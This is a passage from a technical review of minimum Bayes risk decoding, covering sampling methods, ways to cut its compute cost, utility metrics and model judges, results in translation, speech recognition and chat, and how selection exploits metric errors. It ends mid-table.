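The sampling method determines how good the candidates are and how much they differ. Sampling with temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At τ = 2, a token that was 81 times as likely as another becomes only nine times as likely, so the samples vary more. A temperature below 1 makes them vary less.

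Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) found in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* that the best temperature depends on the number of candidates. A low temperature worked better with few candidates because each one had to be good, but a higher temperature worked better with many because the rule could discard bad translations and keep an unusual but excellent one.

Very unlikely tokens are a danger in ancestral sampling because there are so many of them. At one position in an English-to-German translation, all but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, but their combined probability was 21.4%, so ancestral sampling would pick one of them about one time in five. Older methods remove these tokens unevenly. Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, however the probability is spread among them. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set that reaches a chosen total probability,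 and in one case that set contained almost 400 tokens for a total of 90%.

Epsilon sampling instead excludes every token whose probability is below a threshold ε. For one German sentence about a security service enforcing a curfew, nucleus sampling led to a translation in which a guard "keeps watch over the premises". The model gave "premises" a probability below 0.02, so epsilon sampling with ε = 0.02 could not have produced that word. The translation selected with epsilon sampling correctly mentioned the curfew.

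Freitag and colleagues tested the methods with 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility. Professional translators marked the errors in the selected translations. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better.

| Method | English to German | German to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
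|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (ε = 0.02), τ = 1 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 3.61 | 3.02 |
| Top-k (k = 10), τ = 1 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 3.97 | 3.12 |
| Ancestral, τ = 1 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 4.12 | 3.49 |
| Nucleus (p = 0.9), τ = 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 4.09 | 3.57 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.02), τ = 2 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 4.40 | 3.38 |
| Beam search | 1.36 | 1.43 | 4.77 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at τ = 1 had the lowest penalty in every direction, and its lead was statistically significant except over top-k sampling from Chinese to English. Every form of the rule beat beam search. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the BLEURT score in three of the four directions, but the translators found more errors in all four. With a larger and more varied pool, the rule is more likely to select a text that the metric overrates.

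These results seem to conflict with Eikema and Aziz's finding that only ancestral samples give unbiased scores, since Freitag and colleagues used epsilon samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. But unbiased here means faithful to the model, including its unlikely mistakes. Removing those mistakes makes the estimate less faithful, but it can bring the pseudo-references closer to what people would write. When Kamigaito and colleagues varied only the pseudo-references, ancestral samples had the highest bias on five of the six datasets, but they sometimes performed best because they were also more diverse.

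### Speech recognition with 4 to 64 samples

Speech recognition is a good test of whether a few samples are enough, because a recording usually has fewer acceptable transcripts than a sentence has translations. Jinnai compared the rule with beam search on all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. The main recognisers, versions of OpenAI's Whisper, produced up to 64 transcripts per recording by epsilon sampling with ε = 0.01 and τ = 1. Jinnai used BLEU as the utility and avoided word error rate because it was the main evaluation measure. The table shows word error rates as percentages, with the best result from beam widths of 1, 5 and 20 for beam search.

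| Model | Beam search | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Whisper medium | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Four samples were enough to beat beam search with all three models, and using more than eight helped little. On two recognisers from outside the Whisper family, eight samples did worse than the best beam search, with error rates of 4.7% and 3.7% against 4.2% and 3.5%.

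Minimum Bayes risk decoding still beat beam search when there was background noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the large model's error rate on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings was 5.7% with 64 samples, compared with 8.1% for beam search. The method also beat beam search in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, lowering the error rate from 18.0% to 14.2% in Hindi and from 36.6% to 35.4% in Thai.

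The exception was AMI-IHM, a set of recorded meetings, where the rule raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. The increase came from utterances of fewer than six words, many of them fillers such as "yeah" and "hmm". Jinnai thinks this is probably because "yeah" and "yes" have no overlap under BLEU, so the candidates' scores are nearly equal and the choice is close to random. More samples cannot help when the utility function scores the candidates almost equally.

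More samples also don't help when the samples are all alike. Jinnai also tried Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that gives its top choice for each sound such a high probability that random sampling returned the same transcript as greedy search. Raising the temperature enough to make the samples differ ruined the transcripts.

Even where the rule worked, its choices fell well short of the best in the pool. On 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings without added noise, it had an error rate of 3.3%, while using the correct transcript to choose the best of the 64 samples would have given 1.3%. Within a recording, the correlation between a candidate's score and its error rate averaged −0.39, so the score was a useful but far from perfect guide to accuracy.

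### Counting the cost

The standard procedure generates N texts and makes up to N² utility calls. If G is the cost of generating one text and U the cost of one call, the total is

G × N + U × N²

Scoring each of N samples against all N takes N² calls to the utility function, which is 1,024 calls for 32 samples, 16,384 for 128 and 1,048,576 for 1,024. Doubling N doubles the compute for generation and quadruples the compute for comparison, but reduces the expected error of the estimate by only 30%.

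The compute needed for each call depends on whether the metric encodes its inputs separately or together. COMET uses a large network to turn the source sentence, the candidate and the reference into three separate embeddings, then a much smaller network to compute a score from them. For 1,024 samples, the large network runs about a thousand times and the small one about a million times. BLEURT is a cross-encoder, a network that reads the candidate and the reference together, so every pair needs a full run. A model judge, which is a language model that grades one answer against another, also needs a full run for every pair.

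Running time also depends on hardware and programming. In *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024), scoring 1,024 translations of a sentence with the 2022 version of COMET took 23.1 seconds. In *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024), the same task took 0.63 seconds on a different system. A method with a large speed-up over a slow program may therefore still take longer than one with a small speed-up over an efficient program.

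### Making fewer comparisons

A few comparisons are enough to rule out most candidates. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, start with about 256 candidates and only eight pseudo-references when COMET is the utility. They resample the pseudo-references with replacement 500 times, reusing the utilities they have already computed, and count how often each candidate does at least as well as the current leader. They drop any candidate that does so in no more than 1% of the resamples, then double the number of pseudo-references and repeat until one candidate remains or there are 256 pseudo-references.

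For German to English, this cut the average number of COMET calls by a factor of 17, from 65,082 to 3,831, without changing the final COMET score of 78.37. The method chose the same translation as the full rule for 85% of sentences. Where the choices differed, bilingual readers preferred the full rule's translation 48 times and the pruned one 42 times, with 35 ties. The total time for 100 sentences fell only from 398 to 211 seconds, because generating and embedding the texts still took 197 seconds. Beam search took 27 seconds.

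Pruning has no fixed complexity, since the number of calls depends on how quickly the candidates' scores separate. It is also less reliable when the pool is more mixed. When Deguchi and colleagues combined translations from nine models, pruning lowered the average COMET score from 86.7 to 85.1.

Pruning's settings are another difficulty. Jinnai and Ariu tested pruning on dialogue summaries with 64 samples. One setting, which started with one pseudo-reference and used a looser threshold, ranked thirteenth when limited to 1/32 of the comparisons and second when limited to 1/16, although the scores were close. Their own method has no such settings. It finds the medoid with an existing algorithm that halves the number of candidates each round. With 64 candidates, for example, it could compare all of them with one pseudo-reference, the best 32 with two, the best 16 with four, and so on. Each of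 the six rounds takes 64 calls to the utility function, for a total of 384 instead of 4,096.

In general, the method needs on the order of N log N calls, and the user specifies only the total budget. Jinnai and Ariu found that it performed about as well as pruning did with the best settings for each budget, which a user would not know beforehand.

*Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) computes only a sample of the table's entries and estimates the rest. It assumes that the N × N table is approximately the product of two narrow ones, N × r and r × N, where r is small. This is plausible because similar candidates have similar rows. The method starts with a guess for one narrow table, solves for the other by least squares, then swaps their roles and repeats. The product of the two fills in the missing entries, and the rows are averaged as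 usual.

The user chooses what share of the N² calls to make. *Quit While You're Ahead* later tested the method with 512 samples and one eighth of the N² entries. On translation test sets from 2024, the full rule's selected translations had average COMET scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and the method lowered these averages by at most 0.0005.

### Averaging the pseudo-references

A more drastic shortcut is possible when a metric embeds each text separately. Vamvas and Sennrich average the embeddings of all the pseudo-references and compare each candidate with that average, which reduces the number of comparisons from N² to N. If the utility were an inner product, as in Ichihara and colleagues' proof, the result would be exactly the same, because an inner product is linear. COMET's final network is not linear, so the result is approximate. The shortcut also works with chrF, where it averages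 the counts of character sequences instead of embeddings.

They tested it on translation between English and each of German and Russian, with 1,024 samples and BLEURT as an independent grader.

| Method | BLEURT | Scoring time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 73.17 | none | 0.2 s |
| Full rule with COMET | 74.93 | 23.1 s | 27.9 s |
| Averaged pseudo-references | 74.67 | 1.1 s | 5.9 s |
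| Averaging, then the full rule on the best 20 | 74.87 | 1.5 s | 6.3 s |

Averaging cut scoring time by 95% but lost about 15% of the full rule's gain over beam search. Using the average only to pick a shortlist of 20 recovered most of the lost gain and added 0.4 seconds. With chrF as the utility, averaging cut scoring time by 82% without changing quality, but total time fell by only 6% because chrF was already fast.

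Deguchi and colleagues group the embeddings of the pseudo-references into k clusters and compare each candidate with the centre of each cluster, which takes N × k comparisons for N candidates. With 1,024 samples and 64 clusters, computing the scores was 5.7 times faster, including the time for clustering. The whole selection step, which also includes embedding the texts, was 1.8 times faster. The average COMET score fell from 82.2 to 82.1.

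When the candidates came from nine models, the score rose instead, from 86.7 to 87.0. This is probably because the method gives every cluster centre the same weight, however many samples the cluster contains, so a large group of near-identical translations has less influence. That change to the rule can help when one system supplies too many of the candidates, but it also means that the scores no longer estimate expected utility under the model. This test used COMET both to select and to score the translations.

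Averaging and clustering take the least compute, but they don't work with BLEURT or a model judge, the utilities that take the most. These networks have no separate embedding of the reference to average, and the reference texts themselves can't be averaged.

| Method | Utility calls | Works with a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | N² | Yes |
| Confidence-based pruning | Varies, at most N² | Yes |
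| Halving the field | Order of N log N | Yes |
| Matrix completion | A chosen share of N² | Yes |
| Cluster centres | N × k | No |
| Averaged pseudo-references | N | No |

### When generation takes most of the time

All of these methods still generate all N samples. That was acceptable when translation models were small, but current systems often use general language models with billions of parameters. *Quit While You're Ahead* timed the complete process with three open models of 8, 12 and 30 billion parameters, using 512 samples per input and COMET as the utility. Because the comparisons took little of the total time, confidence-based pruning made the process only 1.02 to 1.05 times faster, and matrix completion 1.01 to 1.03 times.

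The paper's own method, QUIT, generates candidates in batches of eight, recalculating the scores and recording the highest after each batch. It groups these records into blocks and stops if the highest score varies by no more than 0.001 within a block. With blocks of eight batches, it can stop after 64 samples at the earliest. This made the process 1.47 to 2.66 times faster. On the 2024 test sets, all the quality measures stayed close to their values for 512 samples.

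Blocks of four batches raised the speed-up to between 2.81 and 5.42 times, but with the smallest model the COMET score fell from 0.836 to 0.832 on the 2024 tests. Blocks of 16 carried less risk of lowering the score but gave a smaller speed-up. The method also works when a reference-free score is used for ranking, where blocks of eight made it 3.43 to 4.12 times faster.

Even after the score is stable, the next batch could contain a much better translation, and QUIT relies on this being rare. Jinnai recommends a similar rule without a score threshold, which doubles the number of samples until the same candidate wins twice in a row. Both rules work with any utility and draw more samples for inputs where the samples disagree.

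### Paying the cost once

Even with these savings, the rule is far slower than producing a single output, and a deployed system has to do the extra computation on every request. If the developer uses the rule to make training data instead, that computation happens once, and the trained model then answers each request with one generation. With 32 samples for each of 10,000 training prompts, the rule needs 320,000 generations and about 10 million utility calls. How many requests it takes before this saves computation overall also depends on how much computation the training uses.

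In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to models that mark the errors in a translation. They used up to 256 samples per input to select the best set of marks, then trained a model to make similar choices with greedy search.

Delay also matters less, because no user is waiting and the work can run in large batches on available hardware. A developer can therefore use a cross-encoder or a model judge that would be too slow for a live service.

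The right shortcut also depends on how the data will be used. Pruning and halving find the best candidate quickly because they do little computation on the others, so they score the lowest-ranked candidates against only a handful of pseudo-references. This is harmless if the training data contains only the best candidate. Preference pairs may also need the worst candidate or one from the middle, and the full table ranks those more reliably.

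## The utility function: word overlap, learned metrics and model judges

Once the samples are drawn, their ranking depends entirely on the utility function u(y, r). Researchers have used four kinds: counts of shared words, comparisons of embeddings, networks trained on human ratings, and language models that grade answers. Most of their developers designed them for human-written references rather than pseudo-references.

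### Word overlap

BLEU uses only the candidate and the reference. It calculates the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A penalty lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set. On a single sentence, one of the shares is often zero, which makes the geometric mean zero, so Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used a smoothed version that adds one to the counts.

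chrF compares sequences of characters, so "translate" earns partial credit against "translated". Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* gives the usual settings, which are sequences of up to six characters and β = 2 in the formula

F = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

Precision P is the share of the candidate's sequences that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate. Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight. A candidate that covers half of the reference and adds nothing else (P = 1, R = 0.5) scores 0.56, while one that covers all of the reference and adds an equal amount of other text (P = 0.5, R = 1) scores 0.83. Swapping the candidate and the reference swaps P and R, so chrF, like BLEU, is asymmetric.

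ROUGE comes from summarization. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the texts have in common. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used the version that weights precision and recall equally, so the score is the same whichever text is treated as the reference.

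All three metrics are fast and work on texts of any length. But BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for a synonym, and chrF gives credit only if the synonym is spelled similarly.

### Embedding similarity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model called BERT turns each token into an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between token i of the candidate and token j of the reference, the calculation, which *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) writes out in full, is

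P = (1/|y|) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

R = (1/|r|) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

where |y| and |r| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. Suppose the candidate is "cheap car" and the reference is "inexpensive used vehicle". If "cheap" has a similarity of 0.9 to "inexpensive", "car" has 0.8 to "vehicle", and the best match for "used" is 0.4, then P is 0.85, R is 0.70 and the score is 0.77. BLEU and ROUGE would find nothing in common. Swapping the texts again swaps P and R, but here the final score stays the same.

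BERT reads at most 512 tokens, which is too short for many chatbot answers, so Wu and colleagues calculated BERTScore with Longformer, which accepts 4,094. They also tried dense embedders, which produce a single embedding for a whole passage. Developers train these models to tell passages apart by topic and general meaning, usually for search. The utility is the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers being compared.

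### Metrics trained on human ratings

BERTScore's fixed formula doesn't reflect which differences matter to people. Learned metrics get this information from human ratings. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built their cross-encoder by adding to BERT a final layer that outputs one number. Only a few thousand ratings were available for some tasks, so they first trained the network on synthetic data. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by deleting words, filling gaps with other words, and translating into another language and back. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered passages, on which the network learned to predict nine signals, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. On translations into English from 2017, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU.

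BLEURT has no access to the source text, so if a pseudo-reference mistranslates a word, a candidate with the same mistake looks right. COMET does read the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, combined the embeddings of the source s, candidate h and reference r into a list of features for the small scoring network:

[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. COMET compares the candidate with both the source and the reference but never compares those two with each other, so it is asymmetric. Rei and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of translations to place the better one closer to the source and reference. They tested it on pairs that people had rated more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. For English to German, it ordered about 71% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68% for BERTScore and 62% for BLEU.

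MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, predicts the error penalty that professional translators would give. Zero is a perfect score and 25 is very bad, so the utility is the negative of the output. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model to read the source, candidate and reference, each labeled. The model learned first from ratings by mostly non-expert readers, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and then mainly from professionals' error marks, which cover only a few. Some training examples left out the source or the reference, so the same model can score a translation with either one missing.

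Juraska and colleagues also found that the ratings contained too few examples of some severe errors. The previous version, MetricX-23, preferred an ordinary translation to a truncated copy only 58% of the time, and to a copy that repeated the whole text only 38% of the time. After training that included deliberately damaged translations, MetricX-24 preferred the ordinary translation at least 96% of the time in both comparisons. This matters for MBR decoding because random samples include truncated and repetitive texts, which metric developers rarely find in the polished outputs of competing translation systems.

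### Model judges

A model judge receives the user's prompt, a candidate and a reference answer, and writes a grade. Prometheus-2-7B, the main judge in Wu and colleagues' experiments, is an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for grading. It also takes a rubric that describes what each grade means, and writes a short explanation before giving a whole-number grade from 1 to 5. For every prompt, Wu and colleagues used the same general rubric that covered qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth.

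General chat models can also act as judges with suitable instructions. Wu and colleagues' instructions to Llama 3 models described the reference as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert", although in MBR decoding it is another sample from the model under test. The judge therefore treats the reference as correct and looks for faults in the candidate, so the two roles are not interchangeable.

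| Utility | Reads the source or prompt | Symmetric | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | No | None |
| chrF | No | No | None |
| ROUGE (equal weights) | No | Yes | None |
| BERTScore | No | Yes | 512 tokens per text with BERT, 4,094 with Longformer |
| Dense embedder | No | Yes | Depends on the embedder |
| BLEURT | No | No | 512 tokens for both texts together |
| COMET | Yes | No | 512 tokens per text |
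| MetricX-24 | Yes | No | 512 tokens per text |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | No | 4,096 tokens in total |
| Model judge | Yes | No | The judge's context window, such as 8,192 tokens for Llama 3 |

Tasks whose output is not ordinary text need utilities of their own, such as the SoftF1 score for marking errors in a translation.

### What professional translators preferred

In 2021, the neural metrics were new and nobody had used them for MBR decoding. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters, then selected from the same samples with each of five utilities: BLEU, chrF, YiSi (which matches embeddings much as BERTScore does) and two versions of BLEURT. Nine professional translators marked the errors in the selected translations, using the same penalty points as in the later tests of epsilon sampling. The table gives the average penalty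 per sentence.

| Method | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Both versions of BLEURT had lower penalties than every other automatic method in both directions. For English to German, they reduced the penalty by 23% and 18% relative to beam search, and both improvements were statistically significant. For German to English, none of the improvements was significant, partly because beam search already made few errors. The human translation into English had the highest penalty because it contained some serious errors.

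The overlap utilities changed little because they mostly selected what beam search would have produced. A common wording is likely to match many of the samples, so overlap favours probable translations. Freitag and colleagues used BLEU to compare the selected English-to-German translations with the beam search outputs. The score was 77 when the utility was BLEU and 40 when it was the newer BLEURT. The translations selected with BLEURT were also far less probable under the model.

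To illustrate the problem with probable translations, Freitag and colleagues give a German sentence that says an outbreak came "mit Ansage". Beam search translated this word for word as "with announcement", while one of the human translators wrote "predictably". In the test as a whole, selection with BLEURT reduced major errors in which a word did not suit the context from 151 to 98 for English to German, and major omissions from 18 to 7.

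A good utility could not make up for poor samples, though. With the larger model, translators gave MBR with BLEURT an average rating of 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.47 for beam search. With a model a quarter of the size, MBR with BLEURT averaged 3.55 and beam search 4.31.

### Answering general instructions

Wu and colleagues extended the method from translation to the broader range of requests people make of chatbots. They tested chat versions of five open models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model produced 30 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.3, and these served as both candidates and pseudo-references.

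They used two benchmarks, both graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and its score is the percentage of answers that beat GPT-4's, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, followed by the average change from greedy search on each benchmark. Best-of-N (here N = 30) selects the answer that Prometheus, grading without a reference, scores highest.

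| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | AlpacaEval change | MT-Bench change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Longest sample | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | +1.7 | +0.13 |
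| MBR with ROUGE-1 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with a dense embedder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.6 | +0.28 |

On AlpacaEval, MBR decoding with Prometheus did best for every model, and its average gain was about twice that of best-of-N with the same judge. With this method, the 13B model scored 23.4%, compared with 22.8% for the 70B model of the same generation with greedy search. The judge could be smaller than the model it graded, since Prometheus has 7 billion parameters and raised the win rates of both 70B models by more than three points.

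The gains from ROUGE and BERTScore are less impressive than they look. In an additional test with two of the Llama 2 models, ROUGE-1 raised the average win rate by 1.9 points, but a single nucleus sample, with no selection, raised it by 1.5 points at the best setting. Most of the gain from word overlap could therefore come from a better way of sampling one answer.

Dense embedders gave mixed results. In the two-model test, SFR-Embedder, the one in the table, lowered the average win rate by 1.5 points and a second embedder lowered it by 0.5, but Nomic raised it by 1.6. SFR-Embedder tended to select long answers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that dense embedders miss the small differences between answers with similar content.

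Wu and colleagues also compared MBR decoding with universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all 30 of its answers at once and picks the most typical one. With two Llama 3.1 models, universal self-consistency raised the average win rate by 2.4 points, while MBR decoding with Prometheus raised it by 4.9.

The improvement with Prometheus was largest for writing tasks and smaller for mathematics and code. For Llama 2 70B, win rates levelled off at about 20 samples, and they rose with temperature, then fell sharply above 1.0.

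All of these scores come from GPT-4o, so a judge with similar preferences could raise them without improving the answers. As a check, four volunteers compared answers from Llama 2 70B to 60 prompts. They preferred MBR decoding to greedy search 18 to 10, with 32 ties, and best-of-N to greedy search 13 to 11, with 36 ties. Both results agree in direction with the benchmarks, but so few comparisons had a winner that chance could easily explain either result.

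### The same judge with and without a reference

Best-of-N is the natural alternative to MBR decoding because it also chooses among samples but needs only one grade for each. With 30 samples, it takes 30 calls to the judge instead of 900.

Freitag and colleagues had compared the two approaches in translation. They re-ranked their 1,000 English-to-German samples with two versions of COMET-QE, which reads the source and the candidate but no reference. These had been the best reference-free metrics in the two most recent international evaluations. Professional translators gave the selected translations average ratings of 4.05 and 3.44 out of 6, well below beam search (4.47) and MBR with BLEURT (4.67). Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding guards against such outliers because they resemble few of the other samples. But the two approaches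 also used different metrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MBR.

Wu and colleagues removed that difference by using each judge in both ways. They tested six judges on MT-Bench, using answers from the same five Llama models. The table shows the average change from greedy search.

| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
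| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR decoding scored higher than best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and model. The combinations share the same 80 conversations, so they are not independent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Within each family, the larger judge also gave the larger gain with MBR decoding. Best-of-N benefited less reliably from a larger judge. Llama 3 70B was a worse judge than Llama 3 8B without a reference, but the best of the six with one.

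Even with references, the judges were imprecise. For answers from Llama 3 8B, the correlation between MBR scores and GPT-4o's grades was only 0.05 to 0.14, depending on the judge. The selected answers were better on average even though the ranking for any one prompt was unreliable.

### Two explanations for the advantage

One of the two reasons Wu and colleagues offer for why MBR decoding beat best-of-N is that judges grade more accurately when they have a reference, as several earlier studies had found. But those studies used good reference answers, and a pseudo-reference may contain the same mistake that the judge should catch.

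The other is that averaging reduces the judge's random errors. Best-of-N uses one grade per candidate, while MBR decoding averages 30. If each grade has an independent random error of about one point, the average of 30 has an error of about 0.18. Averaging also makes ties less likely. Prometheus gives only five grades, so several candidates may tie for the top grade in best-of-N, but an average of 30 grades can take 121 values.

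Wu and colleagues compared only two of the four cases needed to separate these explanations.

| | One grade per candidate | Average of 30 grades |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Best-of-N | Repeated grading without a reference |
| With a pseudo-reference | Grading against one shared sample | MBR decoding |

If repeated grading without a reference did as well as MBR decoding, averaging would be enough to explain MBR decoding's advantage. The judge would need some randomness for this test, or it would give the same grade each time. If grading against one shared sample did as well, having a reference would be enough to explain the advantage. A third possibility is that the 30 pseudo-references show what the samples agree on, which neither test would isolate. To measure that effect, one could grade each candidate 30 times against the same sample. Any remaining advantage for MBR decoding would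 come from having many different pseudo-references.

Evidence from translation supports averaging more than it supports the reference itself. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, scored the same translations with and without a human reference and counted how often the metric ranked two translations of a passage as people did. Removing the reference lowered this share from 55.5% to 54.8% for English to German and from 57.7% to 56.7% for Japanese to Chinese, but raised it from 69.1% to 69.3% for English to Spanish. A reference therefore adds little for a metric trained to work without one, although a general model judge may depend on it more.

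To compare many pseudo-references with a single human one, Freitag and colleagues ranked the 1,000 samples for each sentence by their BLEURT score against a human translation, then checked where different choices ranked. The median rank was 181 for beam search, 18 for the sample closest to a second human translation, and 8 for the MBR choice. As measured by BLEURT, averaging over 1,000 imperfect references selected better samples than using one reference written by a professional. This averaging removed the peculiarities of individual references, which is different from removing a judge's random errors.

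### Reward models as the stronger rival

A controlled comparison needs a judge that can grade both with and without a reference. That excludes most reward models, which score an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself. Wu and colleagues separately tested one reward model, Starling-RM-7B, which is about the same size as Prometheus-2-7B. Best-of-N with Starling raised the average MT-Bench score by 0.34, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR decoding with Prometheus. Starling did better on three of the five Llama models and Prometheus on the other two.

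Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Starling is better at rating chat answers in particular, according to a separate benchmark of reward models, and its continuous scores can distinguish between answers that Prometheus would grade equally. They propose training a reward model that accepts a reference, which would combine fine-grained scores with averaging.

MBR decoding gained more than Starling when it used Prometheus-2-8x7B (0.39) or Llama 3 70B (0.41), but these judges are much larger and each needed 900 calls per prompt instead of 30. The experiments therefore strongly support MBR decoding when the only available grader is a model judge. Where a good reward model exists for the task, best-of-N can match MBR decoding with a small fraction of the compute.

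## How selection exploits errors in the metric

A benchmark score is least trustworthy for outputs that a metric helped to select, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours both good candidates and those the metric overrates. The result is metric bias, the gap between how much selection raises the metric score and how much it raises human-judged quality.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

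Suppose a metric gives candidate i the score sᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ, where qᵢ is the candidate's quality and eᵢ is the metric's error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the highest-scoring candidate will probably have a positive error. Among ten equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the metric overrates the winner by 1.5 standard deviations on average. This average rises to 2.5 among 100 candidates and 3.2 among 1,000.

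If the candidates also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When quality and error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from error is

σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If σ_e is half of σ_q, error accounts for a fifth of the lead. If the two are equal, it accounts for half. The same metric is therefore less reliable for choosing among candidates of similar quality.

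Under these assumptions, a larger pool still gives a better winner. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. If one sample in 500 has a flaw that makes the metric badly overrate it, a pool of ten has a 2% chance of containing one, and a pool of 1,000 has an 86% chance. This fits the earlier test of sampling methods, in which a temperature of 2 usually raised the BLEURT score while professional translators found more errors.

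MBR decoding averages many utilities, which removes only some of the error. The utility of candidate i against pseudo-reference j can be written as

u(yᵢ, rⱼ) = qᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Averaging over more pseudo-references shrinks the last term, which differs from one comparison to the next, but not bᵢ, which is the same in every comparison. For example, if a metric is not very sensitive to numbers, a candidate with the wrong year scores almost as high as it would with the right one, even when every pseudo-reference has the right year. Mistakes that most pseudo-references share also add to bᵢ.

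Müller and Sennrich found early evidence of such a bias. MBR decoding still had biases in length and word frequency, which came from the metrics used as utility functions. Researchers had previously blamed beam search for translations that were too short and overused frequent words.

### Wrong years and misspelled names

Selection favors texts that the metric overrates, so it can also reveal the metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it this way to study COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained two small models to translate between German and English and drew 100 ancestral samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction. One German sentence said that a musician left a band in 1970, but selection with COMET returned a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another case, it chose a translation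 that misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". Most samples had the correct numbers and names, so the metric was at fault rather than the translation model.

To measure the problem, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in a human translation. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

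| Method | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
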